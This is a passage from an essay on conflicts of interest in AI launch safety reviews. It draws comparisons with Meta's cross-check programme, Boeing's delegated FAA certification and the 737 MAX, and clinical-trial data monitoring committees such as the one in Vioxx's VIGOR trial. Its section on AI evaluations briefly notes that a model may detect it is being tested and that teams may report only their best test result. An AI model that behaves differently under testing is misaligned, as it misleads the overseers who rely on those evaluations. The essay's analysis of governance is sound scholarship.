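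In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the guesser guessed too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they kept it secret. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. Advisers may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair, or they may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice. In a dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure, Cain also considered which kinds of organisation might make these problems better or worse.

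Disclosure might work even less well at a launch gate. The guessers wanted the right answer and had good reason to distrust high advice. An executive who is told that the safety lead considers a model safe and will also be presenting it on Thursday may want the launch as much as the lead does. Even a sceptical board member would not know whether to add one percentage point or five to the lead's risk estimate.

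Later experiments were more encouraging about conflicts that people can avoid. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it, so that they could truthfully say they had none. If every launch recommendation listed its signatories' promotional work, some safety leads might decline invitations to present, but this would not help a lead whose job description includes presenting.

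## How a shared boss puts pressure on reviewers: content moderation and aircraft certification

A safety lead who owns no shares and never presents a product may judge a model's risk correctly and still approve it. This can happen when the manager who needs the launch also sets the lead's pay, assignments and chances of promotion. In the blocking rule, the lead's estimate of the risk (*p*) is accurate, but the lead has a lot to lose personally by saying no (*c* is high).

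AI companies publish little about how managers treat reviewers who object. There is more evidence about Meta, where staff who deal with governments have also helped decide which posts stay up, and about Boeing, where employees approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator.

### From a deadline to silence

Suppose one executive manages both the safety lead and the product team, and has promised customers that a new model will be released on Thursday. The executive chose the date before testing began, and it leaves the safety lead less time than the tests need, although nobody asked for a weaker review.

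On Monday the lead writes in a draft report that the team could not rule out dangerous answers. The executive suggests changing this to "we found no clear evidence of dangerous answers". Both sentences are true, and managers often edit reports for good reasons, but the new wording leaves out the doubt that was the reason to delay the launch. One way to tell an ordinary edit from pressure is to ask whether the team learned anything new between the two drafts.

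If the lead refuses the change, the executive can call a meeting with the heads of product, sales and communications. All of them have prepared for Thursday, so the lead is outnumbered. If the lead still recommends waiting, the executive can override the recommendation.

Retaliation may come months later, and the executive may not intend it. After arguing with the lead through several meetings, the executive might honestly conclude that the lead is hard to work with and give the next interesting project to someone else. The lead could hardly prove that the objection was the reason. At the next launch, the lead may stay quiet, and so may colleagues who saw what happened.

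A small change to the blocking rule shows how silence can follow. The original rule assumed that a reviewer's objection always stops the launch. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that the reviewer pays *c* either way. Leaving out any personal gain from the launch, objecting is worthwhile when

*q* × (*p* × *L* − *G*) > *c*,

which means

*p* > (*G* + *c*/*q*)/*L*.

With the cost of serious harm (*L*) at 20 and the launch's value to the company (*G*) at 1, as before, the reviewer's experience changes the result as follows:

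| The reviewer's experience | *c* | *q* | Objects if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections always succeed | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Half of objections succeed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| After an override, expects one in five to succeed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17.5% |
| After an override and a bad pay review | 1 | 0.2 | 30% |

The numbers are invented. In the last row, a reviewer says nothing despite believing a model has a one-in-four chance of causing serious harm and giving full weight to harm to strangers. The rule also suggests that doubling an objection's chance of success helps as much as halving what the reviewer stands to lose by objecting. Reviewers may therefore stay quiet even at a company that punishes nobody, if it overrides nearly every objection.

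Pressure from a shared boss makes a company's records hard to interpret. A year without overrides could mean that reviewers and executives agreed about every launch, or that the reviewers had stopped objecting.

### Facebook's public policy staff

Facebook's public policy staff, who lobby governments and try to stay on good terms with them, have also had a say in what people may post. In August 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees who enforced Facebook's rules in India had concluded that a politician from the governing party should lose his account for hate speech. The company's top public policy executive in India opposed this and, according to the Journal, told staff that punishing politicians from that party would damage Facebook's business in the country.

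A Facebook spokesperson agreed that the executive had raised concerns about the political consequences, but said these were not the only reason the politician had kept his account. The company also said it enforced its rules without regard to party. Facebook banned the politician a few weeks after the story appeared.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, argued that the basic problem was that one policy organisation was responsible for both the platform's rules and its relations with governments. The Indian case partly supports this. The enforcement staff seem to have judged the case correctly, since Facebook eventually did what they had recommended, and a colleague with a different job delayed that action. But India was one of Facebook's largest markets, and a chief executive worried about losing it might also have delayed action without hearing from any lobbyist.

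There is much more detail about cross-check, a programme that gave some users' posts extra review before Facebook or Instagram removed them. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content, examined the programme in 2022. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explains that when a moderator or an automated system found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while as many as four more groups considered it:

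1. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country looked at the post first.
2. If that team thought it broke the rules, the Early Response Team, which could grant exceptions, looked at it next.
3. The Early Response Team could bring in public policy, communications and legal staff if the post posed a significant risk to the company or if teams disagreed.
4. The company's senior leaders could make the final decision.

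If the post was found acceptable at any stage, the process ended and the post stayed up. The regional team could clear a post but not remove one. If a post breaks the rules and each of the four groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it, the post has a 34% chance of staying up. This would be a problem even if nobody had a conflict of interest. A launch gate with the same design would let any one of four approvers release a model, but would need all four to block it.

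The extra reviews also took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States, even though Meta acknowledged that most people see a post while it is new. In one case, a Brazilian football star posted intimate images of another person without consent. People viewed the post 56 million times before Meta removed it, a delay the company blamed on a backlog. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would normally have disabled the account, but it had only removed the content.

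Meta put users on the lists partly for commercial reasons, such as how much they spent on advertising. It also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it removed a post by mistake. The Board took this to mean that Meta wanted to avoid provoking people who could complain directly to its leaders. A moderator has good reason to hesitate before removing such a person's post, because they may have to explain the decision to someone several levels up.

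Meta had a reasonable defence. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said cross-check existed to prevent mistaken removals and to double-check cases where a mistake would be especially serious, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Depending on the period, 30% to 90% of the listed users' flagged posts turned out to be within the rules, so extra review was clearly useful for many of them.

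The Board accepted that such a system could be useful, but concluded that this one seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect important speech. It wrote that lobbying gives public policy teams "unavoidable conflicting incentives", so they should not decide who went on the lists, though they could nominate users. It also recommended that the team running the system not report to public policy or government relations staff. Meta said it would partly implement this recommendation.

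The Board could not establish how often public policy staff had changed a decision, and Meta gave it no data on whether decisions under cross-check were more or less accurate than ordinary ones. The delays and the favouritism can also be explained without a shared boss. A shortage of reviewers seems enough to explain the delays. The favouritism could come from Meta's interest in pleasing its most valuable users, which a new reporting line would not have removed. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed for listed users, and they were also the region where Meta earned the most per person.

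Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its public policy team and its trust and safety team both reported to the chief legal officer, who was a lawyer and not a lobbyist. Because these teams also shared a boss, Twitter is an imperfect contrast, though it is sometimes offered as one.

### Meta's chatbot rules and automated risk reviews

Public policy staff at Meta have also approved rules for AI. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could do, and that had allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesperson said the passages allowing these conversations were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta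 had removed them.

The lobbyists probably had a strong reason to object to this rule, even though the case resembles others in which lobbyists weakened one. Their job was to maintain good relations with governments, and the rule was certain to anger politicians if it became public. American senators called for an investigation within days of the report. It seems at least as likely that few of the approvers read the passage closely, or that each assumed another department had checked it. The case is better evidence that several approvers can miss an obvious problem than that a shared boss silenced anyone.

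Meta's plan to automate most of its risk reviews, described earlier, would change which employees are under pressure. Managers cannot put career pressure on software, but the employees who fill in the questionnaire report to a manager who wants the feature released, and their answers affect whether a human reviewer sees the feature. An employee who is unsure whether a change counts as new or complex would have a reason to decide that it does not.

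In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks took over more of the work. Meta argued that automated checks were more consistent. That may be true for routine changes, but the cuts leave fewer people to notice a misleading answer.

### How Boeing employees approve designs for the regulator

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the design meets safety rules, and someone acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it does. The FAA has long been able to delegate such findings, and since 2009 it has authorised Boeing to run a unit of its own employees to make some of them. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress described the arrangement in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. More than 1,000 Boeing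 employees approved designs, watched tests and inspected parts for the FAA. Boeing still paid them, although during this work they were legally distinct from the company and had to act independently of it, and Boeing had to protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

For example, one group of Boeing engineers might analyze how a fuel tank would withstand lightning, and a colleague representing the FAA would decide whether to accept the analysis. But Boeing had asked many of the FAA's representatives to help develop the company's evidence as well as judge it, as it acknowledged in a November 2016 presentation that the U.S. House of Representatives later published in a hearing record. Boeing warned in the presentation that this could cause conflict, most likely when the company wanted a new method of showing that a design met the rules. Senior engineers were the best people to invent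 cheaper methods, and many of them were also FAA representatives.

The presentation also defined "undue pressure". Its examples, which resemble the steps in the safety lead's case, included giving representatives too little time, assigning them conflicting duties and using pay to threaten them. Boeing also listed "shopping" for a representative who would agree with management. An AI company with several safety leads could do this without overriding anyone, by sending each difficult model to the lead who objects least.

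### What Boeing's reviewers reported in 2016

Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in November 2016, while it was trying to get the 737 MAX certified. By 28 November, 523 of them had responded, and their answers included the following:

| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| I understand how to report undue pressure | 97% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
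| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting line | 24% |
| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
| I am confident that the process will address the issue | 82% |
| I am concerned about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated Boeing after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, called the survey's 39% figure a warning sign and added that four-fifths of that group had perceived pressure more than once. The committee's staff wrote that these employees believed they had experienced undue pressure, which is somewhat stronger than the survey's wording about "potential" pressure. The survey also did not ask whether anyone had given in to pressure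 and approved a design against their own judgement.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised that 97% understood the reporting process. The FAA interviewed about 50 representatives between August 2016 and January 2017 and found no case of undue pressure that Boeing had left unaddressed. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers in how to treat representatives and audited the results.

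The answers about speaking up are harder to reconcile. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of respondents were comfortable raising pressure with their managers but also worried about the consequences of reporting it. They may have trusted their immediate manager but not the people above. Survey comments support this, saying that concerns often came from more senior management, while direct managers tended to understand. Respondents also blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of doing two jobs.

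Nearly a quarter of respondents had experienced undue pressure from outside their reporting line. Giving them a different boss might not have stopped it, because a powerful executive in another department can also cause problems for an engineer.

Escalating a concern does little if everyone further up wants the same thing. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737, tried to stop production on safety grounds, though he was not one of the FAA's representatives. In the summer of 2018 he told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and late parts were making the factory unsafe, and that the military would stop work in such conditions. By his account, the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the whole board, and he told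 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that no director ever replied.

Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into these concerns and added quality checks but had not slowed production. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. Still, the episode suggests that no one at Boeing had both the authority to pause production and a strong reason to do so.

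### What changed after Boeing moved the reporting lines

The 2016 presentation advised managers to consider letting employees who represented the FAA report to someone outside the aircraft programme. Boeing made a similar change in 2021, after the crashes, by separating the administration of these representatives from its design engineers and business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson the representatives could ask for help.

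The FAA expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It found that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still affect representatives' salaries and their ranking for furlough (temporary unpaid leave). Some representatives who had raised concerns said their leaders began treating them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

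Part of the problem was that Boeing had not finished the change. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Boeing's annual audit of how well these engineers did their work for the FAA also included the company supervisor who controlled their pay and careers. An engineer who had rejected one of that supervisor's designs would have had good reason to worry about the audit.

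Other safeguards had similar weaknesses. Managers who decided on pay and promotion could also be responsible for investigating safety reports from their own teams. Boeing had an anonymous reporting system, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Telling a manager may be sensible when the manager is sympathetic, but it sends the complaint through the reporting line that the system was meant to avoid.

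The panel's evidence is mostly interviews, so it cannot show how common retaliation was or how far it had fallen since 2016. Boeing also gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. Some disagreements were ambiguous. When an engineer and an FAA representative argued heatedly about whether a design met the rules, some employees considered the argument itself interference. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

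Safety staff at AI companies may be more exposed to pressure than Boeing's representatives were. The representatives had a legal duty to act independently, and a government agency was supposed to protect them. A safety lead whose executive rewrites a report usually has no such agency to call. But experienced AI researchers can often find another job quickly, which makes objecting less risky. A Boeing engineer who specialises in certifying large aircraft has few other potential employers.

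### Other causes of the 737 MAX failures

Both crashes began when a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Pressure on reviewers only partly explains how this software reached passengers. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design and its performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the FAA's representatives, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The Democratic majority staff wrote the committee's report and did not estimate how much each factor mattered.

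There is some evidence that a representative's silence played a part. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that a Boeing employee representing the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency, and that Boeing did not change the design enough in response. The employee may have feared the consequences of going outside the company or believed that colleagues had dealt with the problem. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on its representatives. Such letters open an inquiry and do not establish that the pressure happened.

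Commercial pressure would have existed under any reporting line. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and had sold the MAX partly on the promise that existing 737 pilots would need little extra training. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, according to CBS News.

Boeing was also promoting the aircraft before the FAA had evaluated it. In a May 2015 email published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an FAA official complained that Boeing was telling customers that computer-based training would be enough. The FAA did not plan to begin evaluating the training until September 2016. The official expected computer-based training to be insufficient, but the FAA later accepted it. This was a larger version of the safety lead's problem with Thursday's presentation, because each airline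 that heard the promise gave Boeing more to lose if it was wrong.

Concealment is a different problem, because even a fully independent reviewer cannot object to something they haven't been told about. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said Boeing staff agreed at a 2013 meeting never to discuss MCAS outside the company. Boeing's engineers also misjudged how pilots would respond when the software went wrong. A reviewer who made the same mistake would have approved the design without any pressure.

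The FAA's own weakness may be the strongest rival explanation. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". FAA employees similarly told the 2024 panel that the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing without consulting the FAA team that oversaw the company. The FAA's experts did not work for Boeing, and Boeing had no control over their pay. Moving a reviewer to a separate organisation therefore helps only if its managers are willing to support a reviewer who says no.

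## How clinical trials take the stopping decision away from interested parties

Boeing's managers could see the evidence about their aircraft as it came in and argue with the people judging it. In many large clinical trials, the company that hopes to sell the drug does not learn how well it works until the trial ends. An independent group of experts, called a *data monitoring committee*, sees the interim results and advises whether to stop the trial.

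Suppose a company is testing a heart drug. Half the patients get the drug, and the other half, the control group, get a placebo. The company takes responsibility for the trial as its *sponsor*. The doctors who enrol and treat the patients are the *investigators*. The trial will run until 400 patients have died, which may take years, and until then neither the sponsor nor the investigators know who is getting the drug. But someone has to know, so that the trial can be stopped early if the drug is killing people.

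### Why sponsors and investigators should not see interim results

An investigator with no money at stake can still bias a trial if they know its interim results. If doctors heard after 80 deaths that the drug seemed to be working, some might stop enrolling their sickest patients, who would have an even chance of getting the placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts this as a conflict of interest in its own right, and its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) therefore advises sponsors to keep a trial's investigators off its data monitoring committee.

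The sponsor could do more damage, because it can change the trial. For example, a drug might be preventing heart attacks but not deaths when another company publishes research suggesting that heart attacks are the better outcome to measure. Switching the trial's main outcome to heart attacks might be good science. But a sponsor that had seen the interim results would know that the switch would turn a failure into a success, and nobody outside could tell how much that knowledge had influenced the decision. Keeping the interim results from the sponsor therefore protects the sponsor too, because it can make the same change without arousing suspicion.

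Sponsors traditionally asked the trial's own statistician to analyse the interim results for the committee, because this person knew the trial better than anyone. This put the statistician in an awkward position, because they then went back to meetings with colleagues who were deciding whether to enlarge the trial or change its rules. The FDA warns that even a statistician who says nothing about the results may give them away by a facial expression.

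Earlier sections described people who knew which side they were on and then misread the evidence. Clinical trials guard against this by keeping the evidence from the sponsor, whose interest in the result is as strong as ever.

### From the Greenberg Report to the current guidelines

In 1967 the US National Heart Institute was unsure how to organise a large trial of heart drugs, and commissioned a report from a committee chaired by Bernard Greenberg. The Greenberg Report called for a board of senior scientists who knew the field but contributed no data to the trial. They would watch for harm as results accumulated, because people closely involved in a trial might not judge its problems objectively. Checking results repeatedly increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, and according to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, the recommendation stimulated research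 on how to allow for that risk.

At first, committees mostly oversaw large government-funded trials. Drug companies began to use them more in the 1990s. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA recommended them for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, and described independence as a matter of degree. Committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent", because the sponsor generally chooses the members, defines their task and pays them.

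FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft replacement for its 2006 guidance, is stricter about conflicts of interest. The 2006 guidance advised against members with continuing financial ties to the sponsor, and the draft adds ties to the sponsor's direct competitors. FDA wrote in 2006 that people with strong views on the treatment might "not be optimal" members, but the draft describes them as usually not appropriate. FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. Some of the objections to the draft concerned early trials. According to RAPS, the drug industry group PhRMA argued that these trials are often exploratory, so the sponsor's team needs the data throughout and a separate statistician may be unnecessary.

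The international standard is less strict. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), from a council of drug regulators and industry bodies, says only that sponsors "may consider" a committee. It calls for members' conflicts of interest to be "managed", so members may still have them.

American regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. The FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness, but in other trials the company can often decide not to have one. PBS NewsHour covered an allegation that Merck had no such committee for some of its research on the painkiller Vioxx.

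### A committee's work, from charter to decision

In the heart drug trial, the committee would ideally start work before the first patient enrols. The sponsor or the committee drafts a charter and the other agrees to it. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, which analyses it will see, who may attend and what it can recommend. Settling this early makes it harder for anyone to adjust the procedure later to suit the results.

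The sponsor then screens possible members, looking for doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Three people can be enough. Apart from a fee for this work, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. But FDA warns that excluding everyone who has ever worked with the sponsor might rule out the people who know most about the disease.

A statistician who has no part in running the trial prepares the interim results. *The Role of SDAC in Health Model* (2019) describes an arrangement for industry trials in which one centre manages the data and another analyses it for the committee. Most trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health use a single centre for both.

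The committee usually begins each meeting with an open session, which the sponsor can attend. They discuss topics like recruitment, dropouts and late data, but nobody presents separate results for the drug and placebo groups. The sponsor's staff then leave, and the committee compares the groups in a closed session attended only by its members and the statistician. Printed reports may call the groups A and B so that a lost copy doesn't reveal which group received the drug. The FDA recommends that committee members know which is which, because 20 extra deaths in the drug group should worry them more than 20 extra deaths in the placebo group.

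The committee then makes a recommendation, most often to continue as planned. This takes only a single sentence, so the sponsor learns almost nothing about the results. The committee can also recommend ending the trial, lowering the dose, warning patients about a new risk, or pausing until it has resolved a particular doubt. If it wants a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed for the decision.

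The sponsor makes the final decision, so it can override the committee's advice, but some trials make this harder to hide. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the protocol for a Dutch study of teenagers with bowel disease, requires a sponsor that does not fully follow the advice to send it to the medical ethics committee and explain why.

### How much evidence it takes to stop early

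If the heart drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the committee applies the same test at five equally spaced looks and stops at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%. More looks raise it further, so a committee that wanted a positive result could get one by testing often enough.

One widely used remedy, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, sets a very high bar at first and lowers it as data accumulate. The test statistic is the difference between the groups divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. A single test requires a statistic above 1.96. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look *k* is

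2.04 × √(5/*k*).

When the two groups are the same size, the statistic is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of all deaths so far. In the heart drug trial, with a look after every 80 deaths, the boundary works out as follows:

| Look | Deaths so far | Statistic must exceed | Weakest result that passes (drug against placebo) | Fewer deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
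| 1 | 80 | 4.56 | 19 against 61 | 69% |
| 2 | 160 | 3.23 | 59 against 101 | 42% |
| 3 | 240 | 2.63 | 99 against 141 | 30% |
| 4 | 320 | 2.28 | 139 against 181 | 23% |
| 5 | 400 | 2.04 | 179 against 221 | 19% |

At every look, the drug group must have 42 fewer deaths than the placebo group. That gap is very large when there have been 80 deaths in total, but modest when there have been 400. The final threshold of 2.04 is slightly above 1.96, so the sponsor gives up very little for the chance to stop early.

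Another reason to ask for more evidence early in a trial is that a trial stopped at its best moment tends to exaggerate the benefit, even if the drug works. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that had studied the same questions without stopping early. By their figures, if the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the shortened ones would on average have found a cut of about 43%. Critics replied that leaving the shortened trials out of the comparison group makes the gap look larger than it is. Stopping early also leaves less time for slow side effects to appear.

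Committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm. If ours used the ordinary threshold of 1.96 for harm, it could stop at the first look with 49 deaths on the drug against 31 on placebo, a gap of 18 instead of 42. Over five looks, this rule would wrongly stop about 7% of trials of drugs with no effect. That may be acceptable, because nobody needs to prove that a new drug is deadly before giving up on it, and patients would die while the committee waited for proof. FDA makes an exception when a drug also seems to be saving lives, since the committee may then need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit.

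The rules limit the committee's freedom to stop a trial for benefit more than its freedom to continue. The committee can continue after a result crosses the boundary for benefit, for example because it is worried about a side effect. But if it stops for benefit before the result crosses the boundary, the 5% error rate no longer holds and the result becomes hard to interpret.

### Vioxx and the missing placebo group

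Merck's VIGOR trial, which ended in March 2000, compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial showed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, as Merck had hoped. But NPR reported in 2006 that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems by November 1999, compared with 41 on naproxen. The safety board let the trial continue.

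By the rough formula above, the statistic for that gap is about 3.5, well above 1.96. The board was watching several outcomes, and with enough of them one will look bad by chance, but this was a large difference in a serious outcome.

But the trial had no placebo group, so the board could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, and the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Curt Furberg, an expert on clinical trials, pointed out the lack of evidence that naproxen had any such effect.

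Merck had appointed Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist, to chair the board. NPR reported that Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. Weinblatt replied that his medical judgement had been independent throughout. A 1% rise in Merck's share price would have earned the couple $730, compared with an average of $55,000 for the company lawyers described earlier, so the financial incentive looks weak. The FDA's later guidance still advised against appointing a chair with such a holding. A board whose members owned no Merck shares might also have continued the trial, since stopping it would have left the question about stomach problems unanswered.

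The published results left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients that happened after a cut-off date for heart problems, although the trial went on counting stomach problems for another month. A researcher who had run trials of similar drugs told Pharm Exec that the safety board had set the cut-off. Whoever set it, the earlier cut-off meant that the trial counted the drug's benefits to the stomach for longer than its harms to the heart, which a charter could have ruled out at the start.

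A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in people at risk of colon polyps. The trial's safety board found significantly more heart problems on Vioxx and recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). Because the control group took a placebo, nobody could attribute its better health to its pill this time. The committee system worked, but the withdrawal came more than four years after VIGOR ended.

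Stopping a trial can also be a mistake. ADAPT tested whether naproxen and another painkiller could prevent Alzheimer's disease. Nissen criticised its investigators for halting it without proper procedures during a period of alarm. The early stop left them with data that nobody could interpret reliably.

### Two disputes over who controls the evidence

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in September 1999 during a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with rights to his research, and both he and the university owned shares in it. The FDA concluded that the trial's own rules had required the researchers to halt it and consult the agency after earlier patients suffered serious liver reactions. The university disputed the FDA's findings and settled with the US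 government in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing.

The case doesn't show that money affected anyone's judgement. The researchers may have continued because they thought the earlier reactions were mild and temporary, and people with no shares make that mistake too. But the trial had a stopping rule, and the people responsible for applying it wanted the treatment to work. A rule written in advance is less effective if nobody independent checks whether the results have triggered it.

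In March 2021 AstraZeneca and a trial's monitoring board disagreed over how the company had promoted its results. AstraZeneca had announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large American trial. Within a day, the US government institute that had helped set up the board said the board was concerned that the company had used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the results. In a letter that reporters obtained, the board said that newer data put the figure between 69% and 74%. AstraZeneca replied that it had used a cut-off date chosen in advance. Two days later it published a fuller analysis, based on 190 cases of Covid-19 instead of 141, which put the figure at 76%.

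The difference between 79% and 76% is well within the margin of error, so the first figure was not far wrong. The board's complaint about the choice of data seems fair, since the company had less flattering results available. The public heard about the complaint only because the board could also take it to a government institute. In an ordinary company trial, a board writes to the sponsor, which decides what to announce.

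### How strong the evidence for independent committees is

Most of the case for independence comes from experience and expert opinion. David DeMets, a statistician who has written textbooks on monitoring trials, told NPR (2006) that the system was good but that there were practical limits to how far anyone could monitor drugs. He knows the subject well, but he has also spent much of his career helping to build the system.

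In 1987, Stephanie Green, Thomas Fleming and Judith O'Fallon published the closest thing to a systematic test of monitoring committees, a comparison of cancer trials run by two American research groups. One group reserved interim results for monitoring committees, while the other shared them with its investigators. Where investigators saw the results, recruitment slowed in about half the trials, and some trials stopped early without a clear answer. The group with committees largely avoided these problems.

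This is fairly good evidence for keeping interim results confidential. It is much weaker evidence for making the committee independent, because a committee of the sponsor's own staff could also keep the results confidential, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A stronger study would give the same interim results to committees with and without ties to the sponsor and compare their recommendations, but nobody seems to have published one. The experiment on auditors described earlier has a similar design and found a modest difference, but it concerned company accounts.

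### What carries over to AI evaluations

A data monitoring committee, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can only make recommendations to someone with a stake in the product. But if a drug company overrides its committee, a regulator can ask for the committee's records after the trial and refuse to let the drug go on sale. Few AI companies face anything similar after overriding a reviewer.

The people running a trial also agree at the start on what to count. Everyone involved in the heart drug trial accepts that deaths matter and can tell when one has happened. Two careful AI testers may disagree about whether a model's answer is dangerous, and about how the rate of dangerous answers in a test relates to harm in the world. Tests of similar behaviour can give conflicting results, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, and a model may detect that it is being tested, a problem that drug trials do not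 have.

Many AI tests have no control group either. If a model gives dangerous help in 12 of 1,000 conversations, the number alone doesn't show whether a search engine would have given the same help. Some developers do ask novices to plan a harmful task with and without the model, and others compare a new model with the previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But VIGOR shows how much a result depends on the comparison, since a new model can look safe beside an older one only because the older one was dangerous.

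AI developers need test results to fix the model, so it would also be hard to keep the results from them. In this respect, testing before a launch is closer to the exploratory drug trials that PhRMA described than to the heart drug trial. A company could still withhold a final set of tests from the developers, or set its release criteria in advance.

AI reviewers can more easily borrow the way trials account for repeated looks at the data. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team runs five independent tests and reports the best one, the chance of a pass rises to about 23%. To keep it at 5%, each test would have to be strict enough that an unsafe model had only a 1% chance of passing. If the engineers repair the model between tests, a later pass is better evidence than this calculation suggests, so a reviewer needs to know both how many attempts there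 were and what changed between them.

A rule like the lower bar for stopping a trial for harm would have helped the safety lead with the unclear test result on Monday, because the lead could have delayed the model without showing that it was dangerous. It is ordinary for a committee to recommend pausing a trial until it has resolved a doubt, and such a pause is close to the two-week wait that the lead found so hard to ask for. The FDA also suggests pausing short, risky trials for a review before doctors raise the dose. An AI company could similarly release a model to a few customers and review what happened before offering it to everyone.

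## Whether separating the two jobs works, and what it costs

Nobody seems to have compared independent and insider committees in clinical trials, but researchers have made similar comparisons for pollution audits in India and mortgages at a European bank. Each compared cases handled in the usual way, by people with a reason to approve them, with very similar cases under a different arrangement.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

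Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. The rules let the regulator strike off a dishonest auditor and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. But taking the measurements properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, and factories paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

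Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
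3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
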